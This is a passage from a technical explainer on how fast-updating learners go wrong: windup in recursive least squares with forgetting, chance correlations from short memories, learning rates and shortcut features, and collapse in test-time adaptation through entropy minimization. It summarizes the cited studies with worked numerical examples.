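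new P⁻¹ = λ × old P⁻¹ + φφᵀ

Here φ is the list of current inputs, and φφᵀ is the information they supply. For a single weight whose input is always 1, the update rate settles at 1 − λ, so λ = 0.99 corresponds to η = 0.01. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) reports that suitable values of λ usually lie between 0.99 and 0.9999, that performance is extremely sensitive to λ, and that engineers typically choose it by trial and error.

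The discount applies to every combination of weights, but new information arrives only for some. If "parcel" and "delivery" always appear together in messages, a spam filter learns about the sum of their weights but not the difference. In a direction with no new information, each step multiplies P⁻¹ by λ and therefore multiplies the uncertainty by 1/λ. Engineers call this growth windup. At λ = 0.99, the uncertainty doubles about every 69 steps and is about 23,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

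Suppose a filter has a weight for the word "Christmas", and the weight's uncertainty grows from 0.01 to about 232 over 1,000 messages that don't contain the word. When the word next appears, with an input of 1, the update rate is 0.996 instead of the usual 0.01. That single message almost completely determines the weight, so a wrong label makes the weight wrong too.

A weak input can do even more damage. With an input of 0.1, a prediction error of 1 would usually move the weight by about 0.001. After the 1,000 empty steps, it moves the weight by about 7, because when the input is small, correcting the error takes a large change in its weight. If the input then returns to full strength, the prediction is off by about 7.

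Some increase in the update rate would be right, since a word's meaning may change while the word is out of use. A Kalman filter allows for this by adding q to its uncertainty at each step, so the uncertainty grows steadily and does not compound. If the filter's usual gain is also 0.01, its gain after 1,000 steps without information is about 0.10, which is ten times the usual rate. Forgetting raises the rate almost a hundred times over the same period.

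Windup can go unnoticed while predictions are good. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, prediction errors shrink to zero even if the inputs never provide enough information to identify all the weights. They suggest monitoring the ratio of the largest to the smallest uncertainty in P, which grows without limit during windup. In one of their simulations, the inputs provided information in only six of ten directions. The predictions looked good at first, but the numbers in P eventually became so unequal that rounding errors made the weights diverge. In adaptive controllers, a lack of informative inputs can also lead to bursting, in which a quiet system suddenly starts to misbehave.

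Large neural networks rarely use the full matrix, because it would have a trillion entries for a million parameters. But Adam's running average of squared gradients also decays while a parameter receives no gradient, which makes the next step larger. At the common decay rate of 0.999, one gradient after a very long gap can move its parameter at most about 32 times as far as usual, counting the later steps over which momentum spreads the movement.

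### Limiting the uncertainty

The simplest remedy for windup is to forget more slowly. At λ = 0.9999, uncertainty grows by only about 11% over 1,000 empty steps, but the usual update rate falls to 0.0001, which may be far too low to follow drift. Engineers can also vary λ over time or reset P at intervals. Several newer methods keep a faster rate and limit the uncertainty itself.

Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, add a small constant, δ, to the information in every direction at each step. This keeps the information from falling below δ/(1 − λ), the level at which the addition offsets the discount, so the uncertainty can't exceed (1 − λ)/δ. In the "Christmas" example, δ = 0.1 limits the uncertainty to 0.1 and the returning word's update rate to about 0.09. Because the added information doesn't come from the inputs,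 it also slows learning when inputs are plentiful, in this case lowering the update rate from 0.01 to 0.009.

Directional forgetting instead discounts old information only where new information can replace it. Goel and colleagues describe a method that measures how much each input contributes in each direction and forgets only where that contribution exceeds a threshold. With this method, the uncertainty of that word's weight would not change during the 1,000 messages without "Christmas".

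| Method | Uncertainty after 1,000 empty steps | Update rate when the input returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 232 | 0.996 |
| Kalman filter | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Forgetting with added information (δ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Directional forgetting | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row is safest against a wrong label but slowest to correct an outdated weight. If the word's meaning has changed, the filter needs about 230 messages containing it to close 90% of the gap, whereas one message is enough with ordinary forgetting. Shin and Lee similarly object that directional methods generally converge more slowly, and they designed their own method to keep the speed of ordinary forgetting.

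Directional methods also need a rule for what counts as information. *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) first discards very weak parts of the input, then forgets only in the directions that the remaining input covers. Lai and Bernstein prove that this limits the uncertainty even when some directions never receive information, and they give a formula for the limit.

In one simulation, a new method and several others estimated four drifting parameters from noisy data. For the first 400 steps the inputs were informative about two of the parameters, for the next 400 about the other two, and for the last 400 about only one combination. Without forgetting, the model could not keep up with the drift. With ordinary forgetting and three other methods, it tracked the parameters the inputs were informative about but made large errors in the rest because of windup. The new method tracked the informative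 directions and left the other estimates nearly unchanged, even with a forgetting factor of 0.5.

The directional method of Goel and colleagues was one of those that wound up, but the settings probably put it at a disadvantage. Lai and Bernstein set its threshold to 0.0001, while the stray inputs in the uninformative directions had a typical size of 0.01. The method would have treated these inputs as information and kept forgetting. Goel and colleagues recommend a threshold above the noise-to-signal ratio, which here would have been much higher than 0.0001.

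The new method's guarantee is also loose. With the settings in this test, the formula allows the uncertainty to reach 5,000, but it stayed close to its starting value of 1. An engineer who needs a firmer limit on any single change can add safeguards to the update itself, such as dead zones, which ignore small errors, or projection, which keeps the parameters within a set range.

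## How accidental correlations enter a fast-updating model

A high update rate lets a model learn accidental correlations, whether an engineer chose the rate or the model set it by treating noise as drift. The strength of these correlations depends on the model's effective memory and the number of features it tracks.

### Many features and a short memory

Suppose a spam filter remembers N messages and tracks p features that have nothing to do with spam. The true correlation between each feature and the label is zero, but in a sample of N messages it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The chance that a given feature's correlation exceeds r in size is roughly e^(−Nr²/2). The largest of the p correlations should lie near the value of r that about one feature exceeds:

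p × e^(−Nr²/2) = 1, so r = √(2 ln p / N)

With 1,000 irrelevant features, cutting the effective memory from 999 to 99 more than triples the largest chance correlation, from about 0.12 to 0.37. Adding features has a much weaker effect because their number, p, appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 features to a million raises the largest chance correlation by 41%.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more precise result. For large p, N times the squared maximum is close to 2 ln p − ln ln p, plus a random term whose distribution the paper gives. The correction lowers the typical maximum slightly, to 0.11 and 0.34 in the two cases above.

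The table compares the rough formula with exact values for 1,000 independent, normally distributed features and equally weighted observations.

| η | Effective memory | √(2 ln p / N) | Median of the largest chance correlation | Value exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 999 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

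The rough formula's value in the last row is impossible, since no correlation exceeds 1. The approximation works only when ln p is small compared with N, and here the ratio is 0.69. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, found that a related quantity, the largest correlation between any two columns of a random table, behaves differently depending on whether ln p / N shrinks to zero, approaches a constant or grows without limit. For short memories, √(1 − p^(−2/N)) is a better rule of thumb. It can't exceed 1, and it gives 0.72 and 0.87 for the last two rows.

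The formula also assumes independent observations. If a feature and the label each have a correlation of 0.8 with their own previous values, 99 observations carry about as much evidence about their relationship as 22 independent ones. Extreme values are also a problem, because a single observation can dominate a correlation. Fan and colleagues point out that even the basic large-sample behavior of the maximum correlation depends on extreme values being very rare when features greatly outnumber observations. Correlation between features seems to matter less. In their simulations, making half of 1,000 features strongly correlated with one another changed the results only modestly.

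A model that combines features can reach a much higher correlation by chance than its best single feature. The squared correlation of the best s features combined is roughly the sum of their individual squared correlations. At a memory of 999, the best of 1,000 irrelevant features typically reaches a correlation of 0.11, but the best ten together reach about 0.29.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the danger with gene data from 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 out of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a 0.92 correlation with the real ones. If all of those measurements were irrelevant, the best single one would still reach a correlation of about 0.46 by chance. They propose comparing such a fit with the best that 25 irrelevant measurements could achieve, and treating it as spurious if irrelevant measurements would often fit as well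 by chance.

### From correlations to weights

Each accidental weight may be small, but a model that adjusts many weights together adds up their errors. Suppose a filter codes each of p irrelevant features as +1 or −1, and each message changes every weight by η × error × feature. The features are independent of each other and of the label, which is pure noise with variance σ². Let V be the average sum of the squared weights, which is also the error variance they add to the filter's predictions. One update changes it to

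V − 2ηV + η²p(σ² + V)

The second term is the correction of old mistakes, and the third is the new noise that enters through all p weights. V stops changing when these two balance:

V = ηpσ²/(2 − ηp)

With one feature, this is the variance of the funnel's position. The same update rate adds more noise when a model has more features. For a single running estimate, η = 0.001 adds only 0.05% to the noise variance, but with 1,000 features it doubles the variance. With 1,000 features, even η = 0.0002 adds 11%, and at η = 0.002 the weights grow without limit.

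A low update rate makes the model slower to learn real correlations. At η = 0.0002, when a feature starts to predict spam, its weight needs about 11,500 messages to move 90% of the way to its new value. Removing irrelevant features reduces the noise without this delay, provided the engineer can identify them.

### Directions the data leave open

Collecting more data removes an accidental correlation only if the data vary enough to contradict it. For example, a heating controller that holds a room at a constant temperature produces data that don't vary enough.

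Let T be the room's temperature above the outdoor temperature and u the heater's power. At each step, T rises by bu and falls by cT, where b is the heater's strength and c is the rate of heat loss. When the temperature is steady, bu = cT, so T/u = b/c. The controller can learn this ratio from steady data, but not b and c separately. If the true values are b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, estimates of 0.1 and 0.05 fit equally well.

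The control theorist Brian Anderson used this kind of ambiguity to explain bursting. Noise moves both estimates along the line on which their ratio is correct, and nothing in the data moves them back. The controller may work well for perhaps a week before the loop becomes unstable.

A simple version of the controller makes the threshold visible. At each step, it chooses the power that should bring the room to its target at the next step, according to its estimates. If both estimates have slid to k times their true values, the result is

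next deviation = (1 − 1/k) × present deviation

At k = 1, the controller removes any deviation in one step. At k = 0.6, it overshoots, but each deviation is a third smaller than the last. Below k = 0.5, the controller underestimates the heater's effect so badly that it applies more than twice the correction needed, and the deviations grow. At k = 0.4, a deviation of 0.01 degrees becomes nearly 10 degrees in 17 steps if the estimates don't change.

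They usually don't stay there, because the swings break the constant ratio between power and temperature, which lets the controller estimate b and c separately. The estimates recover, the room temperature settles, and the slow drift begins again.

Small prediction errors don't rule this out, because on steady data the predicted and real changes in temperature are both zero for every k. A better test is to disturb the system slightly and see how fast it recovers, since overshooting lasts longer as k approaches 0.5. Regular small changes to the target would also keep the data informative, but they would make temperature control slightly worse.

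The same drift can create associations that no observation supported. In the filter that always sees "parcel" and "delivery" together, suppose each word should have a weight of 1. The data fix only the sum, so the weights could drift to 5 for "parcel" and −3 for "delivery". A message containing "delivery" alone would then look strongly legitimate. Windup raises the update rate in directions the data don't constrain, but parameter drift can happen without that increase if the model runs long enough. The variance of the drift grows as nη², so if a model works well for a week, halving η extends that to about four weeks.

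### Fitting the same noise repeatedly

Many neural networks see each training example dozens of times, which is another way noise can affect their parameters. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) studied how much more closely a learner follows its feedback than the truth. For networks, they measured this gap as training accuracy minus validation accuracy.

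In one experiment, up to 40% of the training labels were corrupted at random and the validation labels were left clean. A network that had learned only the true pattern would disagree with the corrupted labels, and so would score lower in training than in validation. A higher score in training is therefore strong evidence of memorization. Because the corruption was random, anything the network learned from it was an accidental correlation.

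The main benchmark covered 30 datasets and 2,700 runs. In a comparison of training methods at 40% corruption, ordinary networks had a median validation accuracy of 65%. Networks with a sparse layer that restricted what they could memorize reached 77%. Co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct examples for each other, reached 81%. The restricted networks had no reliable advantage with clean labels, so their benefit came from reducing the effect of noise.

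The ordinary networks took time to memorize. Their gap first stayed above five percentage points at a median of 24 out of 50 passes through the data. Stopping training earlier might have avoided much of the damage. But these networks all had a learning rate of 0.001, so the experiment does not show whether a lower rate would have helped.

Schonfeld and Wisnia explain the gap with a model that has two running estimates, one following the feedback at a fast rate α_fast and the other following the truth at a slow rate α_slow. After the truth changes by Δ, the difference between them is

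gap(t) = Δ × (e^(−α_slow t) − e^(−α_fast t))

The gap is positive whenever the rates differ. If the fast rate is ten times the slow one, the gap peaks at about 70% of Δ. They conclude that a learner inevitably over-commits to feedback when it absorbs feedback faster than it can evaluate the truth.

The formula is correct, but it explains memorization poorly. Its slow estimate receives the true state directly, which no real learner does. After a change, its fast estimate is on average closer to the truth than the slow one, so a positive gap does not necessarily indicate a problem. The formula also has no noise term, even though the networks' gap disappeared when the labels were clean.

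Schonfeld and Wisnia reanalyzed choices by 292 people aged 8 to 30, who picked between two options, one rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better option switched several times. For each person, they subtracted the share of choices that were objectively better from the share that earned a reward. This gap rose after each switch, and people took an average of about ten trials to return to stable, correct choices.

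If someone chooses the better option a fraction a of the time, these odds give an expected reward rate of 0.25 + 0.5a and an expected gap of 0.25 − 0.5a. Suppose a person chooses the better option 80% of the time before a switch and 20% just after it. The gap goes from −0.15 to +0.15 only because the person hasn't yet changed options, so on this measure a slow response to real change looks like over-commitment to feedback.

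Schonfeld and Wisnia also report that people with larger gaps recovered faster, which they contrast with the damage in networks. But they give a correlation of +0.20 between gap size and the number of trials to recovery, which, taken at face value, means that people with larger gaps recovered more slowly. People with higher fitted update rates had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.29, but this fell to 0.06 after adjusting for noise and the numbers of trials and switches. A smaller study of brain activity used participants' own expectations in place of the truth, so it can't show whether feedback led them away from the truth.

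The network results are the useful part of this work. They show that a model can memorize random errors through repetition, and that limiting its capacity or filtering its examples helps. They provide no evidence that a high update rate causes the problem.

### When larger steps reduce reliance on shortcuts

A higher learning rate can even make a model rely less on shortcut features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data containing an easy shortcut and a harder feature that always predicted the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, the classifier has to recognize handwritten digits. Each digit's color matches its label in 97.5% of the training images, and in the other 2.5% only the shape gives the right answer. Color no longer helps predict the label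 in the test images.

In most experiments, the researchers held the learning rate constant and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. They ran each experiment from at least three random starting points. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but the size of the increase varied widely.

| Data | Shortcut | Network | Learning rates | Lowest and highest test accuracy |
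|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Color of the digit | ResNet18, a standard image network | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68%, 92% |
| Colored MNIST | Color of the digit | Simple fully connected network | 0.001 to 0.5 | 73%, 76% |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42%, 96% |
| Parity | A short string of bits beside a longer one | Simple fully connected network | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55%, 86% |
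| CelebA, photographs of faces | Hair color | Swin Transformer, a pretrained image model | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 41%, 48% (worst group) |

Barsbey and colleagues stopped raising the rate when training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25%. Their "large" rates are therefore near the top of the usable range, and their results are consistent with still higher rates being destructive.

Their explanation depends on confident mistakes. Early in training, networks rely on the shortcut at any learning rate, so they classify ordinary examples correctly and exceptions incorrectly. A high rate makes the parameters, and therefore the output scores, grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident on both kinds of example. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer.

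Suppose a batch of 1,000 images contains 25 exceptions, and the network chooses between two classes. It favors the shortcut's answer by a score of 1 on every image. The loss is 1.31 on each exception and 0.31 on each ordinary image, so the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total. If all scores are five times larger, the losses become 5.01 and 0.0067, and the exceptions contribute 95%. Their share of the pressure to change the scores rises from 7% to 79%. The exceptions now dominate the batch and drive the network away from the shortcut. At a low update rate, this pressure is weaker, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions individually.

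In the experiments, the networks whose loss was at some point most dominated by exceptions also had the highest test accuracy. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers varied the learning rate, not the dominance itself. On Colored MNIST, raising momentum from 0.1 to 0.99 produced almost the same range of accuracy as raising the learning rate. This is consistent with the earlier finding that momentum multiplies the effective rate, although smaller batches and penalties on large weights also helped.

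### A proof that the shortcut comes first

A theoretical result seems to show the opposite. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed stochastic gradient descent on a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are irrelevant.

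Neither of the first two numbers is informative about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them, but it can use the shortcut alone. At the start of training, the parts of the weights that respond to the shortcut and to the XOR rule can both grow exponentially. The constant push that starts this growth is smaller for the XOR rule by a factor of about √d, or ten when d = 100, so the shortcut soon dominates every prediction.

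The shortcut then also keeps the network from learning the XOR rule. The network classifies ordinary examples correctly and with growing confidence, so they produce almost no gradient. The exceptions still produce a gradient, but they are too rare for the network to learn the XOR rule from them in time. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

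The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as d grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some neurons began to learn the XOR rule at around step 500. The shortcut's influence grew, then shrank, but never disappeared. The network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the shortcut and the XOR rule.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified formula for when the real rule overtakes the shortcut in a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the real rule's strength grows exponentially at the rate

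R = 2λ(1−λ) ln((1−λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. If the real rule starts at a strength of 0.001, it takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut at 1% as at 10%, and about 31 times as long at 0.1%. In this formula, doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps but doesn't change the order of events.

### Repeated passes and single passes

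In both the experiments and the proof, the network relies on the shortcut early in training at any learning rate. The results differ by the end, possibly because Barsbey and colleagues passed repeatedly over a fixed dataset, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's network received new examples at every step. Colored MNIST has about 1,500 exceptions to the shortcut among its 60,000 training images. With repeated passes, each exception can keep changing the parameters until the network classifies it correctly, whereas in a single pass it can change them only once.

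Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation. The simulated XOR network eventually learned the real rule from a single pass when exceptions were common enough. Barsbey and colleagues also found that a high learning rate helps mostly early in training. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 photographs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and cutting it to 0.001 at different points. Keeping the high rate for 1,000 steps, only two passes at their batch size of 100, gave nearly all the benefit. This evidence is indirect, however, because CIFAR-10 has no deliberately planted shortcut.

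Two other differences could explain at least as much. Exceptions made up 2.5% or more of the data in the image experiments with planted shortcuts, while the theorem allows their share to shrink to zero. The theorem also covers only small learning rates, whereas Barsbey and colleagues credit the improvement to large ones. The results are therefore compatible, but we can still only guess how much repetition matters, because neither study compared single and repeated passes with everything else held constant.

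Neither study used a changing stream, so applying their results to a deployed model requires a further inference. A model with a short memory can lose all record of the exceptions. If exceptions make up 2.5% of messages, the latest 99 messages contain none about 8% of the time, and the latest 19 contain none about 62% of the time. During such a gap, the shortcut fits every recent message, and a fast-updating filter can quickly undo what it learned from earlier exceptions.

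Noisy labels create a bigger problem. Barsbey and colleagues added no label errors in their planted-shortcut experiments, so a confident mistake usually meant that the shortcut had failed. Suppose instead that a two-class message filter follows a shortcut that fails on 2.5% of messages, and that users mislabel 5% of all messages. The filter will disagree with the label on about 7% of messages, and about two-thirds of those labels will be wrong. Learning from confident mistakes, which moved the image networks towards the real feature, would then mostly fit the filter to label errors.

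A high learning rate may therefore help while a developer trains a model on clean, fixed data, but do harm once the model starts learning from users' clicks. Testing this would require varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the share of wrong labels separately. The benefit also depends on labels from outside the model, because a model that trains on its own confident predictions isn't corrected when its shortcut fails.

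## Models that adapt to their own predictions

Many deployed models never receive labels. A car's vision model, for example, gets no label for whether a shape in the fog was a cyclist, so to adapt to fog it has to learn from its own predictions. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. This can raise accuracy a great deal, but each wrong prediction also becomes feedback for the next update.

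### Minimizing entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the model gives each class 50%, 0.33 when it gives one class 90%, and 0.06 when it gives one class 99%. Tent, short for test-time entropy minimization, minimizes H instead of an error, so it needs no labels. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) describe it in *RDumb* as a foundation for the leading methods.

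For each batch of images, the network recomputes the averages and spreads that its normalization layers use to put signals on a common scale, then predicts a class for each image. Tent adjusts the scale and shift of each normalized signal in the direction that lowers the average entropy of those predictions. The network keeps the adjusted parameters for the next batch.

Suppose a network gives each picture a score z, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A step that lowers the entropy changes the score by

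η × z × p(1−p)

Since p(1−p) is always positive, positive scores rise and negative scores fall. The true label does not appear in the formula. If a dog in fog gets a score of +1, the network classifies it as a cat with 73% confidence. Training on the correct label would lower that score by 0.73η, but entropy minimization raises it by 0.20η, making the network more confident in the wrong answer. The update is largest at a score of about 1.5, or 82% confidence.

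One misjudged dog can affect the scores of all the pictures because they share the same parameters. In a simple example, every score includes a shared shift b, the only parameter that adapts. Half of the pictures are cats with a score of 1 + b, and half are dogs with a score of −1 + b. At b = 0, the network classifies every picture correctly, and the updates to b from cats and dogs cancel.

Suppose a few batches with extra cats leave b at 0.1. The cats' scores are now 1.1 and the dogs' are −0.9, so the cats raise b more than the dogs lower it. With η = 0.1, b passes 1 after about 220 updates. From then on, the network classifies every picture as a cat, so every picture raises b and confidence keeps rising. Accuracy has dropped from 100% to 50%, even though the entropy has fallen.

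A more confident network would have recovered. With scores of 3 and −3, or 95% confidence, both groups are past the point where the push is strongest. If b becomes slightly positive, the dogs push it down harder than the cats push it up, and it returns to zero. The threshold between networks that recover and those that don't is a score of about 1.54 in either direction.

Lowering the update rate does not change this threshold. Halving η doubles the number of updates before collapse. It also makes the first accidental shift smaller, but b grows exponentially, so starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 only doubles that number again. A lower rate therefore mostly delays collapse, whereas in Deming's funnel it permanently reduced the error from noise.

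Press and colleagues simulated a slightly more complex case, with two classes, two features and a normalization layer. They added noise almost at right angles to the direction that separated the classes. With moderate noise, entropy minimization settled on a good solution. With much stronger noise, accuracy improved at first and then fell, because the network could make its predictions more confident by relying on the noise. Its parameters also kept growing. In a real network, this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it could not serve as a warning.

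### Long streams and periodic resets

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to find out how often leading methods fail. It uses photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and gradually replaces one kind of corruption with another, such as fog with rain. Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. The researchers measured a frozen network's accuracy on 463 million corrupted images, then chose sequences that kept its accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%.

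A model counts as collapsed here once it is less accurate than the frozen network. This definition is broader than one that requires the model to give the same few answers to nearly all inputs. The table shows the average accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 over nine runs at each level.

| Method | How it adapts | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Not at all | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
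| Normalization only | Recomputes averages and spreads for each batch | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | Also minimizes entropy | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | Learns from a slowly changing "teacher" copy | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | Minimizes entropy but skips uncertain or repetitive images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original parameters | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
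| RDumb | ETA with a return to the original parameters every 1,000 updates | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent did far worse than no adaptation. Recomputing the normalization for each batch was safe because nothing carried over to the next batch. Of seven leading methods, only EATA outperformed the frozen network at all three difficulty levels. But with a Vision Transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, while the frozen version scored 42.0%.

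RDumb matched or beat every other method in the table, although it was meant as a crude baseline. It did so because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates, then loses accuracy more slowly than it gained it. Resetting every 1,000 updates therefore discards the accumulated errors and requires only a short period of relearning.

The exact reset interval matters little unless it is too short. In a tuning test on separate corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. Resetting every 125 updates lowered accuracy to 42.1% because the network was relearning too much of the time. Even with resets, adaptation can reduce accuracy. One of the nine networks tested on CCC-Hard, a Swin Transformer, scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen.

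Newer methods still struggle on CCC-Hard. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many of them in a single code base. Their frozen ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 1.3%, and ETA, EATA and a 2024 method called CMF all ended below it. ROID, another 2024 method, repeatedly mixes the original parameters back in and reached 12.5%. Adding RDumb's fixed resets raised this to 15.4%, and resetting when predictions began to concentrate on a few classes raised it to 22.2%, more than twice RDumb's score in 2023.

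Fixed resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy on the easier levels, from 49.9% to 49.7% and from 40.5% to 40.1%. ROID was not at risk of collapsing on those levels, so the resets only discarded useful learning.

Lim and colleagues report a score of 0.8% for EATA on CCC-Hard, while Press and colleagues had earlier reported 8.7%. Different settings could explain much of the gap. In Press and colleagues' tests, lowering EATA's penalty from 2,000 to 100 cut its score from 8.7% to 3.8%. A method that needs such careful tuning is risky on a stream without labels, because an engineer can't measure accuracy to tune it.

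Lim and colleagues also tracked how often ETA predicted ten particular classes, all of which stayed equally common in the data. Its predictions were varied at first, but their diversity dropped abruptly, and ETA eventually stopped predicting any of the ten. This is collapse in the narrower sense, and it resembles the two-class network that labels everything a cat.

### Why a shorter test found no collapse

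*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) reports more reassuring results. The study tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes, using 15 corruptions at five levels of severity and starting from a fresh copy of the network each time. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Most of this gain came from recomputing the normalization, which raised accuracy by 12.2 points on its own.

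At the highest severity, adapting with Tent raised average accuracy from the frozen network's 56.5% to 81.4%. Tent lowered accuracy in only six of the 75 conditions, all of them mild corruptions on which the frozen network was already very accurate. With the slightest change in brightness, for example, accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Guha Majumdar and Saha then ran a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six severe corruptions without a reset. No method collapsed. Tent scored 74.4% the first time one type of noise appeared and 76.4% the second time, after 160 batches of other corruptions.

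The length of the stream may be part of the explanation. A CCC run contains about 117,000 batches, and ETA typically reached its peak on ImageNet after about 200. A test of 256 batches could easily stop before a slow decline became visible. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, 13 times the length of a CCC run, and it didn't collapse.

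Difficulty is an explanation that fits the evidence better. With normalization alone, accuracy was about 80% for the CIFAR network at the highest severity, 28% on CCC-Medium and 7% on CCC-Hard. This agrees with the two-class example, in which the shared shift shrank when the classes were well separated and grew when they were poorly separated.

However, a frozen network's accuracy is a poor measure of that difficulty. Lim and colleagues cycled 20 times through four ImageNet corruptions on which the frozen network scored only 3%, and ETA's accuracy rose from 31% on the first cycle to 36% on the last. On a different set of images with 109 classes, the frozen network scored 33%, yet ETA fell from 41% to 34% over 20 cycles. The number of classes doesn't predict whether ETA will decline either, since it improved on the stream with 1,000 classes.

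So difficulty probably explains why models don't collapse on CIFAR-10-C better than test length does, but the two benchmarks also differ in image size, network and type of change, and these experiments did not vary those factors one at a time. Length still matters because a short test can't rule out a slow collapse.

### Confident predictions that rest on a shortcut

Several of these methods assume that a confident prediction is probably right and therefore safe to learn from. That assumption fails when the model relies on a shortcut feature. In the Waterbirds image benchmark, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird in the training pictures. The hard cases are birds on a background that doesn't match.

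*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It fell from 64.9% before adaptation to 54.1% with Tent and 52.4% with EATA, which learns only from low-entropy images. Average accuracy barely changed with Tent, from 83.2% to 83.0%, so tracking only the average would have missed the drop in the worst group.

In that worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy also had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the regions behind each prediction showed that confident correct predictions relied on the bird, while confident wrong ones relied more on the background. A filter that keeps the images with the most confident predictions would therefore have kept many that the network misclassified.

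Suppose a classifier adds two signals, giving a weight of 1 to the bird's shape and 2 to the background. A waterbird on water scores 1 + 2 = 3. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it a landbird with 73% confidence.

Each entropy step uses no labels and strengthens whatever produced the classifier's answer. The waterbird on water raises both weights by 0.14η. The waterbird on land raises the background's weight by 0.20η and lowers the shape's by the same amount, because the shape was evidence against the answer. If both kinds of picture are equally common, the background's weight rises by 0.17η per picture on average and the shape's falls by 0.03η, so the classifier drifts towards the shortcut.

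Swapping the starting weights reverses the result, so the shape's weight increases by 0.17η and the background's decreases by 0.03η. Entropy minimization therefore amplifies whichever signal is already stronger, so it can also remove a shortcut.

### When self-training removes the shortcut

In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied a linear classifier trained on data in which a shortcut predicted the label, then adapted to unlabelled data in which the shortcut was pure noise. They proved that, under certain conditions, entropy minimization shrinks the weight on the shortcut towards zero, and that the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

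The proof replaces entropy with a simpler function of similar shape, e^(−|z|), which is large for undecided scores and close to zero for confident ones. Suppose the real feature alone gives a picture a score of 3, and the shortcut randomly adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is 0.077 with the shortcut and 0.050 without it, so training reduces the shortcut's weight. If the real feature gives a score of 0, the shortcut moves the score to 1 or −1 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases the shortcut's weight.

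The outcome depends on which kind of picture dominates. Chen and colleagues therefore require a starting classifier that is reasonably accurate on the new data and does not rely too heavily on the shortcut. They also rule out data that split into a large group of extremely confident predictions and a small group of uncertain ones. The confident group contributes almost no gradient, so the uncertain group can strengthen the shortcut even though the average loss is low.

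They tested the result on their own version of Colored MNIST, in which color was again the shortcut in training but was unrelated to the label in the new data.

| Probability that color matched the label in training | Accuracy on new data before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

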